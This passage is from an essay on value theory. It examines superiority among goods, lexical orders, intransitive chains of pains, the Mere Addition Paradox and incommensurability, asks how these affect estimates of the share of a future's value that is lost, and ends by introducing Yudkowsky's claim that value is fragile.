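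McTaggart had considered a choice much like Crisp's in the posthumous second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million years of brilliant life with a much longer "oyster-like life" containing slightly more good than bad. He admitted that many people would prefer the brilliant life however long the other lasted, but thought they were wrong. According to Broad (1938), in *Examination of McTaggart’s Philosophy*, McTaggart suspected that we make this mistake partly because we can easily picture the difference in quality between the lives but can hardly imagine the difference between one enormous length of time and a far longer one. He also suspected that we care too little about the very remote future, including the end of the brilliant life.

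McTaggart, who added up the separate values of conscious beings, took the same view of populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he accepted that a universe with millions of lives barely worth living might be better than one with far fewer lives of spectacular value. Parfit later named this the "repugnant conclusion". McTaggart expected some moralists to find it repugnant but saw no reason to think they were right.

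Philosophers still disagree about whether we can trust our judgements about such large numbers. Knutsson lists Alastair Norcross and Broome among those who think we can't. Parfit replied that even if we can't imagine a very large number of people, we understand the belief that no number would be enough. That is true, but understanding a belief doesn't make it reliable, and McTaggart's explanation of how we go wrong is plausible.

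Broad agreed that people make both mistakes, but he doubted that it would be wrong to prefer even 50 years of brilliant life to a billion years as a moderately happy oyster. McTaggart had started from the principle that a longer good state is better than a shorter one if nothing else differs. Broad accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't tell us how much better. The value of an unchanging state might approach a limit, for example according to the formula

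value after *t* years = *Vt* / (*t* + *b*),

where *V* is the limit and *b* is the number of years it takes to get halfway there. If *V* is 10 and *b* is 50, the oyster's life is worth 5 after 50 years, 9 after 450 years and slightly less than 10 after a billion. Each year improves it, but it never becomes as good as a life worth 100.

Broad also thought that a human life can have an elaborate pattern, like an opera, while an oyster's life is like a single note on a tin whistle. The pattern may explain why Haydn's life is so good, but Broad also needs the limit, because an oyster's life that gained 1 unit of value every year would eventually overtake Haydn's. McTaggart could ask why the billionth year should add less than the first if the oyster enjoys it just as much, and the formula gives no reason.

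### Love and virtue

McTaggart himself used limits on the value of other goods to explain how love could be supremely good. Bieber (2014) explains in *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart* that he was attracted to the idea that love is incommensurably better than other goods, but rejected it because it would mean that the smallest increase in love was always better than the greatest possible increase in knowledge, virtue or pleasure. He suggested instead that successive increases in these other goods add less and less value, while the value of love keeps growing in proportion to its amount, so that enough love would be better than any amount of the others.

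On Broad's account, McTaggart can hold this and still prefer the long, dull life, because his limits apply only to the value that a good can add in a fixed time by becoming more intense. Suppose five minutes of pleasure can never be worth more than 10, however intense it is, and five minutes of great love are worth 20. A faint pleasure worth 0.001 every five minutes will add up to more than that love after about ten weeks. McTaggart was also inclined to think that there is no limit to how bad five minutes of pain can be, so even very intense love might not outweigh it.

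McTaggart denied that love is better than any amount of lesser goods, but W. D. Ross held this kind of view about virtue. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he claimed that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* draws out an implausible consequence. If two worlds differ in virtue by a single minor sin, Ross has to prefer the more virtuous one, even if it is full of pain and the other is full of pleasure.

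Ross later decided that virtue and pleasure are good in different ways and so don't belong on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this let him keep the intuition that no amount of pleasure outweighs virtue. But the view also makes it hard to say that virtue outweighs pleasure. Hurka argues that if we can ask whether a child would be better off with more virtue or more pleasure, the two must have some common kind of value. Rashdall and McTaggart constantly needed such comparisons because they believed in several goods and held that we should produce as much good as possible.

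James Griffin's 1986 book *Well-Being* distinguishes two ways one good can outrank another. In what he called "trumping", any amount of the first good, however small, is more valuable than any amount of the second. In "discontinuity", *enough* of the first good is more valuable than any amount of the second. He doubted that broad values such as liberty and prosperity outrank one another as types, because particular liberties vary so much in importance. For example, losing the freedom to criticise the government is much worse than losing the freedom to park outside the town hall.

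### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius (2015), in *Value Superiority*, defines two relations that closely match Griffin's:

- **Strong superiority:** any amount of *A* is better than any amount of *B*. Many writers call this lexical superiority.
- **Weak superiority:** some amount of *A* is better than any amount of *B*.

Weak superiority is possible even when all values are ordinary finite numbers. Suppose *n* units of the lesser good are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so that one unit is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75 and ten are worth about 0.999. More is always better, but the total never reaches 1, so one unit of a higher good worth 2 is better than any amount of the lesser good. If we can divide the higher good, a tenth of a unit may be worth only 0.2, which is less than one unit of the lesser good, and the higher good is then weakly but not strongly superior.

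We can still compare the goods using gambles. An unlimited supply of the lesser good is worth almost 1, so having it for certain is nearly as good as a 50% chance of the higher good and a 50% chance of nothing. Someone can therefore believe that no amount of oyster pleasure is as good as Haydn's life and still prefer a long oyster life to a very small chance of being Haydn.

### Ordering goods like words in a dictionary

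Ross's early view is more extreme, because even the smallest gain in virtue outweighs any change in pleasure. This is a lexical order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If we write each outcome as a pair, with virtue first and pleasure second, then (3, 0) is better than (2, 1,000,000), and (3, 5) is better than (3, 4).

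If virtue and pleasure both vary smoothly, giving each outcome a single number can't reproduce this order. Each amount of virtue would need its own interval of numbers for the outcomes with between 0 and 1 units of pleasure, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a smooth scale has more amounts than there are fractions, so there wouldn't be enough fractions for all the intervals.

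We can add and average ordered pairs, but we can't use them to measure a share of value lost. Suppose the best future is worth (1, 1) and extinction is worth (0, 0). A gamble that gives the best future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise is then worth (*p*, *p*) on average. Forethought's method requires a *p* that makes this gamble exactly as good as the flawed future.

- A future with virtue but no pleasure is (1, 0). If *p* is 1, the gamble is better than this future. If *p* is anything less, the gamble contains less virtue on average and is worse.
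- A future with pleasure but no virtue is (0, 1). If *p* is 0, the gamble is worse than this future. If *p* is anything more, the gamble contains some virtue on average and is better.

In both cases, no probability makes the two options equally good. This violates the continuity condition that Forethought's scale requires, so the share of value lost is undefined. Under a lexical order, a future with pleasure alone is still better than extinction, and a future without pleasure is still worse than the best one. Losing virtue therefore cannot be said to remove 100% of the value, nor losing pleasure 0%.

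Treating virtue as infinitely valuable doesn't help either. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, point out that a 1% chance of an infinitely valuable prize would then have the same infinite value as a 99% chance. Ordered pairs avoid this, because (0.99, 0) is better than (0.01, 0).

But if Haydn's goods are lexically better than the oyster's, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of Haydn's life, with no life otherwise, is better than a guaranteed billion pleasant years as an oyster. Most people who prefer Haydn would probably refuse this gamble. If so, a limit on the value of the oyster's life represents their view better than a lexical order does. With the earlier values of 100 for Haydn and at most 10 for the oyster, a 10% chance of Haydn's life is already better than an oyster's life of any length.

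### A chain of slightly worse lives

We can imagine a long row of lives between Haydn's and the oyster's, each only slightly worse than the one before. Haydn might write one fewer symphony, then have a little less talent, and so on down to a creature that hardly thinks. Jesper Ryberg argued that if the first life is superior to the last, some life in the row must be superior to the next one. It is hard to believe that such a small change could make so much difference.

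Ryberg assumes that a superior good is infinitely better, which would follow if the values of goods added up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show with a counterexample that this argument fails for strong superiority. In it, the first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before.

| | One unit | Two units | Three units | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
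| Good *A* | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Good *B* | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Good *C* | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of *A* is better than any number of units of *C*, because 5 is more than 4. But three units of *B* are better than one of *A*, and three of *C* are better than one of *B*. So if the goods come in whole units, *A* is strongly superior to *C*, although neither *A* nor *B* is strongly superior to the next good in the chain.

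Weak superiority is different. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a chain is weakly superior to the last, some good in the chain must be weakly superior to its neighbour. With three goods, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that *A* is weakly superior to *C*. Then some number of *A*s, say ten, is better than any number of *C*s.
2. If *A* is not weakly superior to *B*, enough *B*s, say 500, are at least as good as the ten *A*s.
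3. These 500 *B*s must also be better than any number of *C*s, so *B* is weakly superior to *C*.

So either *A* is weakly superior to *B* or *B* is weakly superior to *C*. For a longer chain, we repeat the argument one good at a time. The proof assumes that we can rank any two wholes and that the ranking is transitive, two of the conditions that Forethought's scale requires. Step 3 follows from the first two steps by transitivity. The result also applies to chains whose first good is strongly superior to the last, because one unit of a strongly superior good is already better than any amount of the lesser good.

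### Is the jump too large?

The result is awkward for anyone who prefers Haydn to the oyster, because somewhere in the row, enough lives of one kind must be better than any number of lives that are almost as good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed about what to conclude. One option is to deny that the supposed higher goods are superior. The other is to accept that a good can be weakly superior to another that is only slightly worse. According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds the second option implausible, while Rabinowicz isn't worried by it.

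Rabinowicz's position is easier to accept if we calculate the size of the jump. Suppose the first unit of *A* is still worth 5, the first unit of its neighbour is worth 4.99, and each further unit again adds half as much as the one before. The total values approach limits of 10 and 9.98. Nine units of *A* are worth about 9.9805, so they are better than any number of units of the neighbour. *A* is therefore weakly superior, but only because its limit is higher by 0.02, a much smaller difference than the phrase "better than any number" suggests.

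Carlson, whom Knutsson quotes, instead questions the assumption that every step in the chain can be slight. A very good life, in his view, must contain all or most of a list of goods that includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom and the appreciation of beauty. We can always improve a life that has only one or two of them by adding more of the same, but it will never become very good that way. At some step we have to add a new kind of good, and Carlson argues that such an improvement can't be arbitrarily small. This seems right for a whole friendship, but friendship can begin with a nod to a neighbour, which looks like a very small improvement to a life.

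Mozaffar Qizilbash's reply appeals to vagueness. Enough serious illness may be worse than any amount of illness that isn't serious, but since "serious" has no sharp boundary, no illness need be superior in badness to a slightly milder one. Other philosophers avoid the result by denying that we can rank every pair of wholes. This leaves the weaker conclusion that, for a certain amount of one good, no amount of its neighbour is *better*, though the two may not be equally good either.

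The limits in Rabinowicz's reply also have a drawback, because they violate a condition called independence, which requires that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Suppose ten oyster years are at least as good as one minute of Haydn's life. By independence, we can replace each of two such minutes with ten oyster years, so twenty oyster years must be at least as good as two minutes. By the same reasoning, enough oyster years can match any number of Haydn's minutes.

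Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, uses this argument to show that if independence holds, any weakly superior good is also strongly superior. Karsten Klint Jensen had already proved this in 2008 from a stronger form of the condition. The result is a problem for Griffin, who thought that each additional unit of a lesser good could keep its full value even though no amount of that good could match enough of a higher one. If the values add, he can't also hold, as he wanted to, that large amounts of the lesser good outweigh small amounts of the higher one.

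Cato also shows that, if independence holds, even weak superiority between the first and last goods in a chain implies *strong* superiority between two neighbours. One minute of one life would then be better than any number of minutes of a life that is almost as good. This jump is much larger than the one in Rabinowicz's reply, and much harder to accept.

So people who think no length of the oyster's life is as good as Haydn's, and who can rank all the lives in between, must accept either this large jump or organic unities. Organic unities seem the better choice. On the earlier formula, one unit of the lesser good is worth 0.5 alone, so the separate values of ten units add up to 5, but together the ten are worth only about 0.999. The whole is worth less than the sum of its parts because each unit adds less than the one before. The value of whole futures may also be limited in this way.

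### Losing a higher good and losing a lesser one

Suppose a future contains a higher good and an almost unlimited supply of a lesser good, and the total value of the lesser good can't exceed 1. If the values of the two goods add, the share of value lost depends on how far the higher good's value exceeds 1.

| Value of the higher good | Share lost without the higher good | Share lost without the lesser good |
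|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1.01 | just over 50% | just under 50% |

The higher good is superior in all three rows. Losing it always removes more than half the value, but losing the lesser good may be almost as bad. We can conclude that the lesser good hardly matters only if the higher good is worth far more than the limit, and Crisp's case doesn't show that it is. A person might prefer Haydn's life however long the oyster lives, but only by a small margin.

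A good can also be superior to each of several goods without being superior to all of them together. If a future contains a higher good worth 2 and three lesser goods worth almost 1 each, the total is about 5, and losing the higher good removes about 40% of it. The loss would be more than half only if the higher good were worth more than all the lesser goods combined. If the future contains only a trace of the higher good, losing it removes little value, unless the order is lexical.

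Under a lexical order, the difference between losing a higher good and losing a lesser one is as large as it could be, though we can't express it as a percentage. No amount of pleasure could make up for a future's loss of all its virtue, but the smallest increase in virtue would more than make up for the loss of all its pleasure. Ross's early view therefore strongly supports the claim that a future without virtue would be a disaster, and gives almost no support to the same claim about pleasure.

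Two goods can't each be superior to the other. If enough friendship is better than any amount of knowledge, then no amount of knowledge can be better than that much friendship. So if someone argues that a future without friendship would lose most of its value because friendship is a superior good, they can't make the same argument for knowledge. However many goods we value, the argument works for at most one.

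Which good is superior may depend on what people already have. In an appendix to the paper by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, Broome and Rabinowicz compare nourishment with entertainment. When food is scarce, any improvement in nourishment may be better than any change in entertainment, and when food is plentiful the reverse may be true. A well-fed world without entertainment might then gain more from its first song than from any amount of extra food. But extra food could be worth hardly anything there, so it doesn't follow that a world without songs has lost most of its value.

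Carlson's theory of a very good life allows several goods to be essential at once, because it treats a life with the right combination of goods as superior, rather than any single good. He requires only "all or most" of the goods on his list, so a life that lacks just one still meets this requirement. If he required every good, a life without one of them could never become very good, however much it had of the rest.

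## From torture to mild headaches: values that do not fit on one scale

The proof about the row of lives between Haydn and the oyster assumes that we can rank any two lives. It also assumes that "better than" is transitive, so that if each of three lives is better than the next, the first is better than the third. Some philosophers reject one of these assumptions, and much of their evidence comes from a chain of pains that Stuart Rachels devised. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes one version:

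- A is one year of excruciating agony.
- B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain.
- C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B.
- The chain continues in this way to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, such as a headache.

B seems worse than A, because it is hardly any milder and lasts a hundred times as long. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on through all 25 steps. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache must be worse than the agony. But most people think a mild headache is better than a year of agony, however long the headache lasts.

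In *Rethinking the Good*, a summary of his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has asked audiences around the world. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is about two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which the victim later forgets and which has no lasting effects. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter, more intense pain in the first case and the life without torture in the second.

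These are informal polls, and Temkin doesn't say how intense the pains in the first question are. The answers show that people accept a general principle about pain, but not that they would apply it at every step of the chain.

Three claims are now in conflict:

- Every step in the chain makes things worse.
- The last pain is better than the first.
- "Better than" is transitive.

Temkin once concluded that transitivity is false. He now thinks each claim is very hard to give up, and compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who reaches to save each one just as he is about to let it drop.

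### The Mere Addition Paradox

Derek Parfit had found a similar conflict in population ethics in 1984. The table shows three worlds, with invented numbers for how well off people are.

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| Small | One billion people at 100 |
| Enlarged | The same billion people at 100, and another billion at 50 |
| Equal | Two billion people at 80 |

The enlarged world doesn't seem worse than the small one, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody. The equal world seems better than the enlarged one, because it has no inequality and people are better off on average. But many people also think the small world is better than the equal one, since everyone in it is better off than anyone in the equal world.

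If "better than" is transitive, these judgements can't all be right. If the small world is better than the equal one, and the equal one is better than the enlarged one, then the small world must be better than the enlarged one after all. Giving up the preference for the small world over the equal one is risky, because we can then repeat the argument with ever larger and less happy populations until we approach the conclusion that McTaggart accepted and Parfit called repugnant.

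### Values that change with the comparison

Temkin proposed an explanation of Parfit's paradox in 1987, in an article that led Rachels to think about transitivity. Part of the explanation is that when we compare the enlarged world with the small one, its inequality may not count against it, because the inequality arises only from adding people who have good lives. When we compare it with the equal world, the inequality seems to matter a great deal, because the same two billion people could all have 80. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses Temkin's claim that equality is "essentially comparative", meaning that the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes may depend on which outcomes they are.

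Temkin contrasts this with what he calls the internal aspects view, on which an outcome's value depends only on what the outcome itself contains. An outcome worth 1,013, for example, would be worth 1,013 whatever we compared it with. This makes "better than" transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. It also means that two equally good outcomes compare in the same way with any third.

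Organic unities are compatible with the internal aspects view. Temkin allows that different ideals may interact in complex ways within an outcome, as pleasure and awareness do in Moore's example. The enjoyment of beauty may be worth far more than the sum of its parts, but Moore still assigns it a single value.

On the essentially comparative view, an outcome may have no value that stays fixed across comparisons. When we compare neighbouring pains in Rachels's chain, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration. When we compare the agony with the headache, what matters is that agony ruins part of a life, while a mild headache hardly affects it. Rachels (1998) similarly relies on the principle that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. If the relevant factors change in this way, no pain has a fixed sum of badness, so we have no reason to expect the comparisons to form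 a consistent ranking.

Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denies that comparative value leads to intransitive rankings. How good a meal is might depend partly on what else you could have eaten. But once the menu is fixed, each meal on it can have a single value, and the ranking of those meals will be transitive. To reject transitivity, Temkin needs a meal's value to change depending on which other meal it is compared with, even when the menu stays the same.

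### Is "better" transitive by definition?

Broome thinks that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean, just as "longer than" is. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. On his view, someone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A has misunderstood "better".

Temkin replies that people can define "better" in this way, but that the word has a more important use. In this use, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B, taking into account everything relevant to that comparison. If different factors are relevant to different comparisons, our reasons may favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and a definition can't rule this out.

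This is a good reply to Broome, but Nebel (2018) raises a harder problem in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. He constructs chains that combine good and bad experiences. Anyone who gives up transitivity because of these chains must either accept that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel thinks is impossible, or stop calling anything good. Temkin may be more willing than most people to stop calling outcomes good in themselves, since he allows that there may be no fact about how good an outcome is apart from a comparison. But this would be a serious loss, because we could no longer say that a happy life is simply good.

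### The money pump

Suppose you think that every pain in Rachels's chain is better than the next, and that the headache is better than the agony. You are about to suffer Z, the headache, and someone offers to replace it with Y for a dollar. You think Y is better, so you pay. You then pay another dollar to replace Y with X, and so on. After 25 payments you face a year of agony, and you pay one more dollar to have the headache instead. You have spent $26 to end up where you started. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that a rational person's preferences must be transitive.

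Temkin answers that the argument shows only that it would be irrational to keep acting on such preferences. Someone who wants their life to go well can see what is happening and refuse to trade. Rachels also says that a rational person would stop, because you "might as well put dollar bills down the garbage disposal". In his view, the argument assumes that we should always choose the better of two options, and people who reject transitivity will reject that assumption too.

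Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, objects that Temkin and Rachels then need another account of rational choice. Suppose you can freely choose any pain in the chain. A sensible rule is to choose one that is no worse than any other, but every pain in the chain is worse than some other pain. The headache is worse than Y, Y is worse than X, and the agony is worse than the headache. The rule therefore gives no guidance, and you might as well choose at random and risk choosing the agony. This problem is more damaging than the money pump, because you can't avoid it by refusing to trade.

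Temkin accepts that much ordinary reasoning depends on transitivity. People choosing between seven cars often compare two at a time and discard the worse one. If a discarded car could still be better than the one they end up choosing, discarding it would be a mistake.

### Which step is wrong?

One way to keep transitivity is to accept that the headache is worse than the agony, as some utilitarians do. They can point out that nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years, just as critics of the Haydn case say that nobody can imagine the length of the oyster's life. Temkin replies that similar chains can involve many people living at the same time instead of one person living for a very long time. He thinks no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could justify an innocent person's years of agony. But a huge number of people is about as hard to imagine as a huge number of years.

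Handfield avoids this dispute with a chain of twelve experiences that runs from a month of torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to many years of a mosquito bite. Even people who distrust their judgements about enormous numbers can be confident that the mosquito bite is better than the torture. They must then reject transitivity or at least one of the eleven steps.

Handfield doubts the steps because saying that every one of them makes things worse means making many claims at once. Suppose you are 95% sure about each of the 25 steps in Rachels's chain. If your mistakes are independent, you should be only about 28% sure that you are right about all of them. Temkin could answer that the judgements aren't independent, because they all follow from one plausible principle. But Handfield reports that Temkin allows the principle to have exceptions and claims only that it holds throughout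 some chains. Making the steps smaller may increase our confidence in each one, but it also adds steps.

There may also be a psychological explanation. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve suggests that people decide such cases by similarity. When two pains are almost equally intense, people may ignore the difference in intensity and compare only their durations. Suppose the intensity falls from agony to almost nothing in 25 equal steps. Each step covers only 4% of the fall, which seems safe to ignore, but someone who ignores it every time has ignored the entire difference between agony and a headache.

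This gives us a reason to distrust the steps as a group, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If we can rank all the pains, some pain must be no worse than a slightly more intense one, even though the milder one lasts a hundred times as long. Many philosophers find this as hard to believe as the similar jump between Haydn and the oyster, and some have tried to avoid it by denying that we can rank all the pains.

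### A lawyer, a clarinettist and Mozart

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the current idea of incommensurability to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Two options are incommensurable in this strong sense if neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's test is whether an actual or possible third option is better than one of the two but not the other.

In Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the legal career came with a slightly higher salary, it would be better than the original legal career, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the two original careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So the careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

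The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the "small-improvement argument". It applies to her comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. If Mozart had written one more good opera, he would have been slightly more creative. But that would hardly prove that he was more creative than Michelangelo, so the two were not exactly equal to begin with.

Chang thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.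 She concludes that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be "on a par".

This argument also relies on a chain and on the assumption that a small change can't make a large difference. The example of pains gives us reason to doubt that assumption. If we can't trust it when we move from agony to a headache, it is not clear why we should trust it when we move from a bad sculptor to Michelangelo.

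Broome explains the same examples as cases of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative. The improved Mozart is then another borderline case. The claim that Mozart was more creative is false on Chang's view and neither true nor false on Broome's.

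Broome argues that vagueness and incommensurability are incompatible, and that since vagueness certainly exists, we should reject incommensurability. His argument depends on his "collapsing principle", to which several philosophers, including Carlson, have offered counterexamples. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructs a model that allows both vague comparisons and incommensurable options. In a 2022 chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome observes that colours behave like careers, since two different colours may seem neither equally red nor one redder than the other. He gives two general arguments that vagueness explains such cases, though he considers neither conclusive, and a third that applies only to "better".

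The dispute is still open. Andersson and Hsieh, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article in 2025, advise caution about Broome's original argument. They also describe the simpler possibility that one career is better but we don't know enough to tell which.

### Breaking the chain

Gaps in the ranking can make the judgements about pain consistent. Suppose that H is neither better nor worse than I, that Q is neither better nor worse than R, and that every other step still makes things worse. The agony is then better than B, B is better than C, and so on to H, but H is not better than I. We therefore cannot conclude that the agony is better than the headache, so we can say that the headache is better without giving up transitivity.

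Handfield points out that one gap would not be enough. If the only gap were between H and I, then the headache would be worse than I, the agony worse than the headache, and H worse than the agony. By transitivity, H would be worse than I, so there would be no gap between them.

With two gaps, someone who can choose any pain in the chain also gets sensible guidance. Every pain except I and R is worse than some other pain in the chain. A rational person would not choose the agony, because it is worse than the headache. Handfield imagines someone with preferences like these who can't decide between years of flu and a longer spell of migraine, even when one comes with a small payment.

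But gaps can also cause a money pump. A musician might switch to a legal career and then to a musical career slightly less successful than the first, with each new career neither better nor worse than the one it replaces. Each switch seems permissible, but together they leave the musician worse off. Handfield's solution, taken from the economist Michael Mandler, is to keep what you have unless the alternative is definitely better. This prevents the loss, but it means that what you should choose may depend on what you started with.

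The gaps also have to persist through very large changes in duration. If pain I were merely too short to be worse than pain H, making it last a million times longer would make the chain work again. So no length of I can make it worse than H, although it is only slightly milder. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call this "radical incommensurability" and consider it a significant drawback. They find that explaining the gaps by vagueness has a similar drawback. Chang admits that such persistence is unusual, since a large enough salary can make one of two comparable careers better, but she thinks it may be plausible in chains like this.

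Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, suggest that some pains are only *almost* worse than the ones before them, which would explain why every step seems to make things worse. On their account, one thing is better than another if it ranks higher on every reasonable way of weighing the relevant considerations, and almost better if it ranks higher on nearly every reasonable way.

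We can illustrate this with torture, serious pain, moderate pain and a mild headache, each milder but much longer than the one before. Reasonable people agree that unbearable pain is worse than any amount of bearable pain, but they disagree about where unbearable pain ends.

| The mildest unbearable pain | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Torture | Serious pain, moderate pain, headache, torture |
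| Serious pain | Moderate pain, headache, torture, serious pain |
| Moderate pain | Headache, torture, serious pain, moderate pain |

Torture is better than serious pain in two of the three rankings, serious pain is better than moderate pain in two, and moderate pain is better than the headache in two. Yet the headache is better than torture in all three. With 26 pains, each step can make things worse in 24 out of 25 rankings, while the headache is still better than the agony in every one. It would be easy to mistake the near-agreement about each step for complete agreement.

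This is the best explanation so far of why the steps are so convincing, but it doesn't remove the jump. Each ranking in the table has a point at which a slightly milder pain, however long it lasts, is not as bad as the pain before it. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that their model needs such thresholds as long as each ranking covers every pair. Their model replaces one sharp boundary with reasonable disagreement about where the boundary is.

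Hájek and Rabinowicz note that we could also interpret the rankings as ways of making a vague word precise. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, thinks vagueness may often be the most natural explanation of these chains. This explanation is plausible for pain, since "unbearable" is vague.

Gaps in the ranking are less helpful with the Mere Addition Paradox. If the equal world is better than the enlarged one, and the small world is better than the equal one, then the small world is better than the enlarged one, even if we can't rank every pair of worlds. But we could say that the small world is neither better nor worse than either of the other two. We would then avoid concluding that the equal world is better than the small one, though we would also have to stop claiming that the equal world is worse.

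### Losing a good when value is comparative

Suppose a future has a modest population and close friendships. We weaken everyone's friendships slightly and multiply the population by 100, and we repeat this until nobody has any friends. Each change might seem to be an improvement, like each step towards Parfit's repugnant conclusion, but the last future might seem far worse than the first. If value is essentially comparative, all these judgements may be correct. We then can't say how much value the future lost until we say what we are comparing it with.

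When a future loses one part and everything else stays the same, the obvious comparison is to the same future with that part restored. But this comparison shows only which future is better. To calculate a share of the value, we also need a zero point, such as extinction, and the relevant factors may change when we compare the flawed future with extinction.

Suppose the complete future is worth 100. When we compare it with a future without friendship, we may think mainly about what the friendless people are missing, and value their future at 40. When we compare the friendless future with extinction, we may think mainly about the good things those people still have, and value it at 90. The loss of friendship then removes 60% or 10% of the future's value, depending on the comparison, and on the essentially comparative view neither figure has to be a mistake.

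Forethought's gambles can't fix this, because they require a transitive ranking. Without transitivity, the friendless future might be exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, and also exactly as good as another future that is itself as good as a 70% chance. We could then no longer use the percentages to compare the friendless future with others.

Temkin doesn't claim that transitivity is false, so this follows from one possible response to his arguments. It counts against the claim that a future missing one thing is worth almost nothing, but equally against a confident claim that the loss is small.

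### Losses without a percentage

If values are incommensurable, we can still say that the complete future is better than the one without friendship, so the loss is real. But we may be unable to rank the friendless future against some gambles between the complete future and extinction. The table lists three possibilities.

| The friendless future is better if the chance of the complete future is | The gamble is better if the chance is | Share of value lost |
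|---|---|---|
| below 10% | above 40% | between 60% and 90% |
| below 20% | above 90% | between 10% and 80% |
| only 0% | only 100% | no useful limits |

In the first row, the future has lost more than half its value, because an even gamble is definitely better than the friendless future, but there is no exact percentage. In the second row, an even gamble is neither better nor worse than the friendless future, so we can't say whether most of the value is gone. In the third row, the future has lost value, but we can't use gambles to tell how much. If Broome is right, it is indeterminate which percentage in each range is correct, whereas if Chang is right, none of the percentages is correct.

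Using gambles raises a further difficulty when some outcomes have no ranking. In a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Caspar Hare, a coin toss decides between two careers that are on a par. The first gamble gives you law on heads and music on tails, with a small bonus either way, while the second gives you music on heads and law on tails, without the bonus. The bonus seems to make the first gamble better. But however the coin lands, the first gamble's career with the bonus is not better than the career you would have got from the second. Philosophers disagree about whether you have a reason to take the bonus, so even if we agreed completely about the outcomes, we might not know how to rank the gambles.

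A 2025 essay, *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, draws on Temkin and Chang to question arguments that give great weight to the long-run future. It proposes that transitivity and addition on a single scale are least secure in population ethics, where those arguments most depend on them. The disagreements about Parfit's worlds give this some support. But some comparisons between futures are easy. If two futures differ only in that one lacks friendship, nearly everyone will agree which is better.

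Irreplaceable goods are not necessarily incommensurable. James Griffin pointed out that a good can be irreplaceable even when we know how it compares with the alternatives. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one scoop of chocolate may still feel that the vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate. Similarly, nothing else in a future might replace friendship, but its loss might still have a definite and fairly modest size.

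A loss can also be grave when it can't be expressed as a percentage. Suppose the complete future would be better than the friendless one even if it lasted only a tenth as long. Most people would then call the loss of friendship grave, and we would need only to rank the two futures to show this. To say that the friendless future had lost more than 90% of its value, we would also need the value of a future to be proportional to its length.

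## A future that repeats one perfect experience: the claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some, though not all, of the things people value are such that a future lacking just one of them would be worth almost nothing, however well it did in every other way. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a future would be worse without friendship, which most people would accept.

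Yudkowsky isn't asking for a future that resembles the present. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and goals he couldn't understand. What he fears is a dull future, and he gives three examples:

- A mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one "highly optimized experience" and replays it until the end of time.
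- A mind seeks the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things.
- A system with no experiences makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this is possible.

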